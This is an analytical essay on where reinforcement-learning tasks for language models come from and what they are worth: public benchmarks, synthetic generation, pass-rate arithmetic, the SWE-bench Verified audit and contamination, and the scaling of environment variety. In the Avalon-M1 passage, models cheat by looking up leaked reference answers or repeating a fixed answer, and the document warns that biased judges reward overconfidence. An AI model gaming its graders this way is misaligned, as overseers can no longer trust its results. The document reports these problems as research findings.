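No program can compute the right answer for an essay or a piece of advice, so *Kimi K2* (2025) has the model score its own answers against a rubric. *Autodata* (2026) generated questions together with rubrics and used a separate judge, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, to score a small Qwen model's answers during training. Training on 1,300 examples from a simple generator raised the small model's average score on held-out questions from 0.630 to 0.727. Examples from a more elaborate generator raised it to 0.774.

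The simple generator also produced the test questions and their rubrics. The higher scores therefore show that the model got better at satisfying machine-written rubrics, but not whether those rubrics rewarded the right things.

The judge's score for an attempt has three parts:

$$s = q + b + e$$

Here *q* is the real quality of the answer, *b* is the effect of any consistent bias in the judge, such as scoring long or confident answers too highly, and *e* is random error. RL compares attempts at the same task, so a bias that raises every score equally has no effect. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of tasks. But if the judge scores confident answers too highly, training makes the model more confident whether or not it is right, and generating more tasks with the same judge doesn't correct this.

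Letting a model simulate the environment carries a similar risk. If the simulator wrongly reports that a command worked, the model being trained learns to rely on a command that fails in real software. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that environments written as programs are easier to control and check, while learned simulators can cover a wider range of situations.

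A lab can use even a small set of human judgements to find where its model judge disagrees with people, though people have biases too. Chen and colleagues knew that their quality checker was right only 79% of the time because people had labelled a test set for it. A public set of careful human ratings could provide the same check for judges of essays or arguments, and a few hundred ratings might be enough to reveal a large bias. Forecasts don't need a human or model judge because events eventually settle them.

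### Public sets as seeds

A lab that finds a public set too small for training could still use it as a seed from which a model writes many new tasks. In a related approach, NVIDIA rewrote existing mathematics and coding problems as command-line tasks for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It also had a DeepSeek model write other tasks to cover situations that existing benchmarks largely missed.

Public tasks are useful as seeds for synthetic problems only if a lab's other seeds are worse, and for programming the others apparently are not. Sancaktar and colleagues compared problems generated from solutions to real contest questions with problems generated from random stretches of 25 to 50 lines of public code, which any lab can get for free. The contest seeds gave slightly faster progress in programming when the model trained only on synthetic problems, but the random code worked better when the synthetic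 problems supplemented real ones, probably because it added more variety.

A public set is more useful as a seed when it shows what a good task in an unfamiliar field looks like, which may take very few examples. *KARL* gave its question writer only a handful, to show the expected format. If this holds elsewhere, the first 20 tasks in a public set may provide most of its value as a seed, and the next 1,000 may add very little.

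Sometimes a lab takes only the definition of a skill from a public benchmark. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built an environment for financial research in company filings. It targeted the abilities measured by a benchmark from the testing firm Vals AI, but NVIDIA generated its own questions. The benchmark influenced the training even though NVIDIA did not need its questions. It may also have become a worse test, because a model that has practised on close imitations could score higher on it than on other financial work. Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that overlapped with known benchmarks, but such a filter does not keep out new questions in the same style.

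Generating new tasks from seed tasks is harder when the grading depends on human judgement. A model that changes a programming problem can run the new code to get the new answer, but if it changes an argument that an expert has rated, the old rating may no longer apply, and someone has to judge the new version.

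## When a public task still teaches a strong model

How much a task can teach a model depends on how often the model already succeeds at it. Suppose a start-up's model repairs a faulty program in half of its attempts, and a leading lab's model repairs it in 99 out of 100. Training can push the start-up's model towards its good attempts and away from its bad ones. The lab's model rarely fails, so it has almost nothing to learn from the task.

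### The chance of a mixed group

The most common RL method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), learns only from mixed groups, meaning those with at least one success and one failure. How often a group is mixed depends on the pass rate *p* and the number of attempts *G*. If the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability *p<sup>G</sup>* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*<sup>G</sup>*. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

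$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, 16 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 56% | 96% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

With 16 attempts, the start-up gets a mixed group practically every time, and the leading lab gets one about 15% of the time.

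A model also learns more from some mixed groups than from others. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, every attempt's score is 0.5 away from the group's average. If 15 succeed, the average is about 0.94, and each success is only 0.06 above it. The adjustments to the model then add up to less than a quarter of those from the group with 8 successes, at least in versions of the method that don't rescale these differences.

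The lab still pays for the groups the model learns nothing from. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 64 attempts cost $480, or $120 for a group of 16. At a pass rate of 50%, the model can learn from nearly every group, so each useful group costs about $120. At 99%, each useful group costs about $800 on average. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because models tend to write less on tasks that are easy for them.

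By this formula, most groups of 16 contain no success when the pass rate is 2%, which explains why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. One of them also suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The formula doesn't explain this upper limit, because at 70% nearly every group still contains both successes and failures. Dropping the task presumably makes room for harder ones that the model will learn more from. One interviewee would also include some tasks that the model always fails, since these become learnable as it improves.

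Developers automatically filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard for their model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect sorts tasks into easy, normal and hard pools according to how often the model solves them, then controls how many it draws from each pool. The company discards attempts at tasks that the model always solves or always fails. Before starting RL on their code-repair tasks, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba ran the model on them and removed the ones that were too easy or too difficult. A downloaded set therefore shrinks before training begins, by an amount that depends on the model. As models improve, they learn less from a set of fixed difficulty.

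*RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes an environment from Prime Intellect's public library in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia pages. Training in this environment raised a small Qwen model's score from about 55% to 89%, level with much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI would have gained much less from training those two models in it, because they already scored about 89%.

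### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A low pass rate suggests that a task set can still teach a model only if the model could have solved the tasks and the grader would have recognized a correct solution. On SWE-bench Verified, flawed tasks caused many of the failures. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, and kept 500. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on the set. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

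OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the prompt. In one case, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the prompt doesn't give, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the prompt specified. One prompt describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests cover all three faults that the original programmer fixed at once.

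OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that o3 struggled with, so the flaw rate for the whole set of 500 is probably much lower. But those 138 are also the tasks that matter for training, because o3 consistently solved the other 362 and could have learned little from them. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which leaves at most 56 tasks, or 11% of the set, that were both sound and difficult for o3. Even fewer would be difficult for newer models.

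Flaws can also make a task too easy. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), a study of RL on the public SWE-Gym set, scored models on 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks and excluded two because a model could pass them without changing anything.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the release notes for a version of Django.

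To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the original human repair and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, and a judge model rated the answers. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the repair or specific wording from the task's prompt. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

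The three companies may not have trained on SWE-bench Verified on purpose, since its repairs come from popular public repositories and a model can pick them up from ordinary training on public code. Either way, contamination makes the tasks less useful for RL. A model that remembers a repair passes nearly every time and learns almost nothing. If it remembers the repair only sometimes, training rewards it for remembering.

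A public benchmark also loses training value at careful labs because they want to keep it for measurement. OpenAI advises developers to search their training data for canary strings, unusual pieces of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that others can find and remove those files. A lab that follows this advice will not train on the benchmark, so in the formula for counterfactual training value, *p* (the chance that the lab uses the set) is close to zero, however good the tasks are.

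### Training on a benchmark's own training questions

Some benchmarks come in two parts, with a training split for practice and a test split for the final score. A lab can train on the first part without spoiling the second. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a different team from the one at Alibaba, asked how much better a model does if it cheats and trains on the test questions themselves. They measured

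$$\text{gap} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

where *P*<sub>test</sub> is the score of a model trained on the test questions and *P*<sub>train</sub> is the score of a model trained on the training split. They gave both models the same test.

They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and four benchmarks. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions about healthcare. These are the larger model's scores after RL, in per cent:

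| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of training split | Whole training split | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Cheating made almost no difference. The gap was never more than about 1% for either model, compared with between 5% and 36% under supervised training. Gaps were similarly small with another RL method, with a Llama model, and on three further benchmarks of medicine, logic and general knowledge.

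The 23-point gain on HeadQA is the least certain result. The study lists identical scores for the untrained models and for models that had supervised training on the HeadQA test questions, so one set may be a mistake.

The study shows that RL on public questions can improve a small model on new questions of the same kind, and that the improvement doesn't come from memorising answers. It doesn't show that the public questions teach much that other mathematics problems wouldn't, because nobody trained a comparison model on other problems. If anything, the results suggest that other problems would have worked just as well. The test questions were no better for training than the training split, and on three of the four benchmarks a tenth of the training split produced at least 90% of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain. A lab that already has some questions of the same kind would probably gain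 little from a public set.

Some of the improvement may come from getting used to a type of question. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), researchers trained models on half of a benchmark's questions without using the correct answers. The models then scored almost the same on the other half as on the half they trained on, so the training hadn't taught them the answers. A lab can provide the same kind of practice with questions it generates itself.

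Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested how far the gains extend by training models on 2,000 similar problems and testing them on progressively less similar ones. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 points on the least similar, but with only 80 problems at each distance, that loss amounts to two problems. In another test, they changed a rule of mathematics, such as the order of operations, and told the model to use the new rule. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The researchers report no score for the untrained model on these altered problems, so RL may not be the reason the model did badly.

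The difficulty of the training problems had a clearer effect. Models trained on hard MATH problems also did well on easy ones, but training on easy problems helped little with hard ones. This gives labs another reason to drop tasks once their model can do them.

All this evidence comes from small models, and most of it is from mathematics. The researchers did not test a leading lab's models, and they say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for code.

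### Who trains on public task sets

The clearest cases come from developers that publish what they trained on. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, on tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic, online research and software engineering. Senghaas and colleagues report that the company released all the environments it used. But Prime Intellect also runs the library that holds them, so it wasn't choosing an outsider's work over its own. Brown says that hundreds of people have contributed to the library, many by adapting existing benchmarks for RL. Prime Intellect's staff check a smaller selection by hand.

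General Reasoning, a small company, comes closer to being an independent user. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments. The company built most of them, but many were open, and nearly all the open ones needed repair before use. The team also found several ways for models to cheat, such as looking up a leaked reference answer or giving the same answer every time. The free environments therefore took a good deal of engineering time to use.

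NVIDIA, a very rich company, also uses public material. It trained Nemotron 3 Super on Reasoning Gym, though a collection of puzzle generators is very different from a fixed list of 1,000 tasks.

Other developers give totals without saying where the tasks came from. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes RL on about 120,000 coding environments, some based on real code and some synthetic. They may include public task sets, or Xiaomi may have built them all. DeepSeek made its own code-repair tasks from public code on GitHub, which is evidence for the value of public code but not much evidence for the value of task sets that other people publish.

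OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish lists of their training tasks. OpenAI's contamination tests show that their models have seen some benchmark material, but cannot show whether anyone used it for RL.

Public benchmarks can also enter a model's training data through a supplier. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that some Chinese data companies help customers raise their benchmark scores by selling "sprint packages" closely related to a benchmark and rewording its questions. A lab that buys one may be training on reworded public questions without knowing it.

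### Chinese labs and American suppliers

Instead of using public sets, developers behind the leaders can also buy tasks that the leaders paid for first. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) says that a few American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the labs following them, often in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. If so, a trailing developer should compare a free public set with the discounted price rather than the price the leading labs paid.

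The evidence for these sales varies in strength. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises two investigations. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, a figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of labelling, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine American companies to work for Chinese labs, though some may not have sold environments. It reviewed data indicating that one of them, Mercor, had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

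Huxiu puts China's budget for advanced training data at about 2 billion yuan (roughly $280 million) at most. The two figures cover different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither is reliable enough to show how much Chinese labs depend on American tasks.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that these environments were a large part of why Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 improved. They do not cite a contract or a training report.

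Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert's account of visits to most of the country's leading labs, reports that they found the data for sale relatively poor and often preferred to build environments in-house. Researchers spend a good deal of their own time on this, and ByteDance and Alibaba have labelling teams to help. Huxiu's article suggests one reason for the labs' dissatisfaction, reporting that in some orders the first 5% of the data is carefully labelled and the other 95% is padding.

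Both accounts can be true, since a lab may build most of its tasks and buy the rest. Either way, these labs spend money and researchers' time on private tasks when they could download public ones for free, so they evidently don't think public sets cover everything they need.

### Why use is weak evidence of value

A developer's decision to train on a public set doesn't show that the set made much difference. A lab may add any free task that its model solves on some attempts and fails on others, without checking whether another task would have taught it more. INTELLECT-3 was trained on six kinds of task and Avalon-M1 on 147 environments, and we can't tell which of them mattered just because the final model is good.

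Labs have more reason to run ablations on tasks they buy, because someone has to justify the expense. They may skip that test for a free set.

A few results come closer to a real comparison. *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduced OpenSWE, a public collection of 45,320 coding environments, of which about 10,000 passed a stricter quality check. Models trained on it consistently did better on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on SWE-rebench, an older public collection. If a small developer would otherwise have used SWE-rebench, this difference is close to *G*<sub>set</sub> − *G*<sub>displaced</sub> in the formula for counterfactual value. It doesn't measure what OpenSWE would add for a lab whose alternative is a large private collection.

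In each of two other comparisons, both models were trained from the same base model. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on the base model that Zhipu had used for its own GLM-4.5-Air. INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, about 8 points more than GLM-4.5-Air. General Reasoning built Avalon-M1 on the base of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Zarov and colleagues report that it beat NVIDIA's finished model on every benchmark when each ran in its best setting. So a small developer that relies partly or wholly on open environments can outdo a much richer company's training of the same base model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the tasks, because the training methods and computing also differed, and Avalon-M1's best setting often involved several copies of the model working as a team.

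### Who gains most

For ordinary coding tasks, public sets probably do very little for leading labs, whose models already pass most of the tasks and which can buy or generate more. Public sets help many small developers and university groups a good deal. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes the supply of tasks and environments as one of the main bottlenecks in research on coding models, and a public set lets these groups do research they otherwise couldn't. The computing need not be expensive. In the SWE-Gym study, each training run on the three main sets took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours on a single machine with eight chips.

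"Trailing developers" also include companies such as Alibaba, which has more than 800,000 code-repair tasks of its own. Chen and colleagues applied their methods to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, then Alibaba's flagship model, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Such a company may be months behind the leaders and still have no use for another thousand public tasks of the same kind.

Even small developers now have plenty of public coding tasks. SWE-Gym has 2,438, SWE-rebench has 21,336, OpenSWE has 45,320 and SWE-smith, which plants faults in working code, has about 50,000. Together they total roughly 119,000, though some may overlap and many are of poor quality. *daVinci-Env* reports that scores rose by a similar amount each time the training data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, adding 1,000 tasks to a collection of 10,000 would raise scores by about a seventh as much as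 doubling it would, and adding them to 119,000 by about an eightieth as much. The first few public sets probably helped small developers much more than the next one will.

Large, capable models still learn from small sets of hard tasks. According to a guide by Mercor that EconoTimes summarises, specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor sells such tasks and so has an interest in publishing good results, but training on 1,700 expert-built tasks also improved Kimi K2.7 Code. Neither experiment compared the tasks with others that the developer could have used, so the results show that such tasks can be useful but not how hard they would be to replace.

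If an outside group published tasks this hard, leading labs might gain the most from them. Suppose a leading lab's model passes a task 10% of the time and a small developer's model passes it 0.1% of the time. With 16 attempts, the lab gets a mix of passes and failures 81% of the time, while the small developer gets one less than 2% of the time. The task would be nearly useless for the small developer's RL because its model would almost always fail, whereas the easy repair was useless to the leader because its model almost always passed.

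Small developers can get around this by training on records of successful attempts, but the records have to be good. OpenSWE's models were trained this way and reached 62.4% and 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, supervised training on the MATH training split lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.8% to 23.6% when the examples contained only questions and answers, and to 42.0% when they included reasoning written by a stronger model.

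## Whether variety counts for more than volume

An outside group cannot match a rich lab on volume, but even a small public task set could matter to the lab if it differs enough from what the lab already has. Ten environments for a kind of work the lab has never covered would be the only ones it has for that work, and they might also help its model cope with unfamiliar software.

Several experiments have compared variety with volume, and in most of them variety mattered more. But the models were small, as were most of the collections, and in none of the experiments were an outsider's environments added to a leading lab's own.

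### Attempts, tasks and environments

Zhang and colleagues, who argue for building many more environments, distinguish three ways to enlarge a model's training. If a lab already has the calendar program that gives wrong dates, it can have the model attempt the same repair more often. It can also add tasks, such as other faults for the model to repair with the same tools. Or it can add an environment with different rules, such as a spreadsheet program that the model operates by clicking. An environment's rules cover which actions the model can take, what those actions do, what the model sees and what feedback it gets.

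By this definition, an environment is new only if the model could detect the difference while working in it, so rewriting hidden code is not enough. The environment must also be usable beyond the tasks it came with, so a copy of a website in which only the buttons for particular tasks work counts as more tasks rather than a new environment. Zhang and colleagues largely accept that more tasks are enough when a model will always work under the same rules. They claim an advantage for new environments only where the model has to adapt to new rules.

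### Puzzles that get harder as the model improves

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested variety with 400 small, hand-written environments. Each one is a program that generates problems of a single type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or integrating a function, and checks the answers. The model has to work out each answer without running code.

The environments adjust their difficulty to the model. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0, and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. After about 128 attempts at the highest level reached so far, the program adds the next level if at least 90% were right. It draws problems only from the four highest levels reached, so the easiest ones are no longer used.

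This keeps the problems near the limit of the model's ability, where it has the most to learn. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on only the two easiest levels, it eventually had nothing left to learn from them. When they used all levels from 0 to 100, only a small share of the problems were at a suitable difficulty for the model.

To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers built four collections of training environments, each containing the one before. The smallest had only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a game, and the other two had 16 and 256 environments. The researchers trained four models on each collection with identical settings, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training.

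All four models did better on the test as the collection grew. The smaller collections also had enough problems, because even the multiplication environment can produce an unlimited number. Zeng and colleagues show these results as curves and do not state the size of each gain.

Another experiment used all 400 environments. It began with a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. A further 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 GPU-hours raised the score by only 0.49 points.

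This comparison comes close to measuring counterfactual training value, and the difference, *G*<sub>set</sub> − *G*<sub>displaced</sub>, is about 2.9 points. But the new environments also adjusted their difficulty, which the old problems did not, so variety may explain only part of the difference.

The puzzles also differ from one another less than the word "environment" suggests, because in every one the model reads a question and writes an answer. Zhang and colleagues might well classify them as 400 task families within a single environment. The experiment is good evidence that new kinds of problem help with other new kinds, but it provides little evidence about new software.

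### Variety and volume on one scale

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured variety and volume separately. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, software repair, web browsing and the use of apps. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, one at a time, and fitted a curve to the results:

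$$L = K \times D^{-\alpha} + L_{\infty}$$

Here *L* measures how often the model fails (it is minus the logarithm of the success rate), *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the failure that remains however large *D* becomes. *K* is a constant. The larger *α* is, the faster the removable part of the failure, *K* × *D*<sup>−*α*</sup>, shrinks as *D* grows. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a code tool:

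| What increases | *α* | Cut in removable failure from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

The percentages compare rates and can't be read as points on a test, because the removable part may be larger in some rows than in others. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that He and colleagues tried. They also found that adding tasks did almost nothing when there were very few environments.

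The researchers then tested which differences between environments help most. Changing the tools or the form of the feedback gave an *α* of 0.28, about the same as adding tasks. Adding a new repository, app or website gave 0.44. In one test on software repair, they replaced 64 variants of one repository with eight variants each of eight repositories, which kept the number of environments the same. The success rate on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

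Zhang and colleagues would probably count a new repository with the same tools as more tasks under the same rules. In this study, however, new repositories helped more than new rules did. An outside group may therefore add more by finding unfamiliar material than by inventing an unusual interface for familiar material.

### What carries over between environments

If variety helps because skills carry over, training in one environment should improve a model in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time and tested each model in all five. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's gains in percentage points.

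| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by searching) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The larger of the two models gained an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The 3-billion-parameter model gained about 51 points where it trained and 3.3 elsewhere. But skills carried over well within an environment. Training the larger model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones by 60.1 points.

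Some individual effects were large, though the averages don't show them. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both involve writing good searches and picking out the relevant result. Training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59% to 10.25%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to rely on the list. The smaller model's WebShop score rose by 13 points after training on BabyAI, so the direction of an effect can depend on the model.

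Training in several environments mostly avoided such losses. When Xi and colleagues trained a WebShop model further on TextCraft, it did slightly better on TextCraft than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed (86.5% to 86.32%). Training on all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them.

If skills transfer poorly between environments, a lab's existing environments are poor substitutes for a new one, but the new one will do little for the model's other skills. If skills transfer well, the new environment will help more widely, but the lab's own environments may already teach much of what it offers. A small outside set is therefore most likely to be valuable for a specific skill that the lab wants and has not covered, and less likely to improve a strong model in general.

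### Changing only the software around the model

A lab can also add variety without new tasks by changing the harness, the software through which a model acts. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, shows it the results of its actions and controls how much of the history it can see. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five parts of a harness, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations. In one version, the tools have meaningless names and are mixed with decoys that do nothing.

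Training used 18 combinations of harness parts, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. Two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained with these combinations on 13,500 office-type tasks. Other copies of the models trained on the same tasks with a single harness. The tests used 18 unseen combinations and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which was also absent from training.

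Training with GRPO on the varied harnesses raised the smaller model's average score from 29.8% to 39.0% and the larger model's from 37.3% to 42.8%. The gains extended to Claude Code. The larger model lost almost nothing on the original harness, where its score on one benchmark fell by 0.19 points.

More variety was not always better. For the same amount of training, the smaller model did worse with all 243 combinations than with the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the ones in the test. Eighteen combinations picked at random also did worse than the chosen 18. On one benchmark, going from one harness to three added 11.4 points, while going from three to 18 added only another 4.0.

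This experiment suggests that variety helps, but it offers weaker support for using outside sets. A lab can rename tools and rewrite instructions in its own tasks without outside help, so a public set that differs from those tasks mainly in its interface is easy to replace.

### When a lab already has thousands

The formula fitted by He and colleagues implies that returns fall steeply as a collection grows. Suppose a group publishes five environments of average usefulness. With *α* at 0.41, adding them would cut removable failure by 3.8% for a developer that has 50 environments and by 0.1% for a lab that has 2,000. The lab's removable failure would already be less than a quarter of the developer's, so its absolute gain would be about 170 times smaller. The figures for the lab are an extrapolation, because He and colleagues worked with at most a few hundred distinct environments.

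Training on more environments raised scores in two experiments, but the gains slowed at different points. *Agent-World* (2026) describes training on 10, 100, 500 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. It jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly. In *EnvScaler* (2026), where the models learned from records of attempts, the steepest gain came from the first 20 environments.

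*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from going from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, because the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10.

Returns fell much less in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), which covers one kind of work, building whole code repositories. The first 3,000 environments raised the model's score from 23.8% to 36.5%, or about 4.2 points per thousand, and another 2,577 raised it to 46.4%, or about 3.8 points per thousand. *daVinci-Env* likewise found no levelling off in code repair.

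Variety may explain these two results, although they appear to favor volume. *From Repositories to Training Environments* says the larger collection did better because it includes types of repository that the smaller ones missed. Coding may be so varied that even thousands of environments do not cover it. If so, a lab that already has thousands of coding environments could still gain from more, though it can also generate more automatically.

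Adding new kinds of environments can even lower a model's scores. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 200 image-based environments. With computing held fixed, scores fluctuated and sometimes fell as they added types. They then chose 30 environments that together required a broad range of abilities, overlapped little and did not push the model's training in opposite directions. On single-step tasks in unfamiliar environments, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.8% before training, 17.6% after training on all 200, 17.9% with a random 30 and 21.0% with the chosen 30.

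Part of the problem was that 200 environments shared the same computing, so each got less training. Pictures also made it worse. Training one model on a mixture of environments, instead of a separate model for each, lowered scores by 10.7% with pictures but only 1.3% when the same environments used text. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated domain with billions of possible tasks, variety improved transfer, but a large amount of it made it harder for the model to learn new groups of tasks later.

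To be useful to a lab with a large collection, a new environment needs to exercise an ability that the collection doesn't cover, without interfering with the rest. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they don't know what the collection contains.

### Who can supply the variety

Labs can also generate variety. He et al. put the cost of a synthetic environment at $4.10 and a synthetic task at $0.18. When they used equal numbers of real and synthetic environments, each synthetic one was worth about 0.71 of a real one. Training on a mixture did worse than training on real environments alone only when synthetic environments outnumbered real ones by more than about nine to one. For tasks, the threshold was about three to one.

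Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models write their puzzle environments, but found it hard to get clear instructions and reliable graders without human help. DeepSeek has since had models build more than 1,800 environments, so this problem is probably smaller now.

Real material costs more than material a model can invent. By He and colleagues' estimate, adding new repositories, apps or websites is the best use of a budget until they cost more than about $40 each. They think a repository with working tools and a grader probably costs more than that, and a copied website certainly does. At those prices, a lab might do better to buy more tasks, even though a new website would teach its model more than any single task. A lab avoids the purchase price when the environment is free. The $40 figure comes from small models and may be far too low for a lab whose model earns billions, but by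 the same reasoning, public sets built on real and unusual material should be more useful than sets a model could have invented.

### Gains from very few examples

Some results suggest that neither variety nor volume matters much. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL on a single problem, repeated many times, matched RL on thousands. The model also improved in subjects other than the problem's own. The researchers conclude that the model could already reason this way and that training only brought the ability out.

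If that is the usual case, a tiny public set could produce a large gain, but so could a tiny set the lab made itself. The lab would need an outsider only to point out which ability to bring out. The result is also hard to extend to leading models, because their earlier training, which included a great deal of RL, has probably already brought out whatever one example could.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that training in a single realistic simulation of office work also improved a model on other tasks. Its makers believe the improvement came from the realism, the range of difficulty and the scoring criteria written by experts, but confirming this would require testing each feature separately.

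*EnvScaler* ranked its environments by similarity to the test, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both models improved a good deal, and their scores differed little, which casts doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from difference itself. Perhaps the models learned general habits of using tools, which almost any decent environment would teach. If so, an outside set's difference from a lab's own sets would add little, at least until the lab's model had learned those habits.

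### An experiment that would settle it

The missing measurement is the gain from a small outside set as the developer's own collection grows. An experiment could start with one model and collections of 20, 200 and 2,000 environments. At each size, the researchers would train four copies of the model with the same computing:

- one on the collection alone;
- one on the collection plus 20 outside environments of a new kind;
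- one on the collection plus 20 more environments of a kind it already contains;
- one on the collection plus 20 environments that a model had generated from a short description of the new kind.

They would test every copy on unseen tasks of the new kind and on environments from unrelated makers. The first test would show whether the outside set teaches the skill it targets, and the second whether it helps more widely. The copy trained with generated environments matters most for judging whether such environments could replace the outside set. If it did as well as the copy trained with the outside set, the outsiders would have contributed only the idea, which a one-page description could have conveyed.

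If the outside set's lead over the other copies persisted at 2,000 environments, variety would be a good reason for rich labs to use small public sets. If the lead disappeared between 200 and 2,000, such sets would mainly help trailing developers. The differences may be smaller than a percentage point, so the researchers would need to repeat each run several times.

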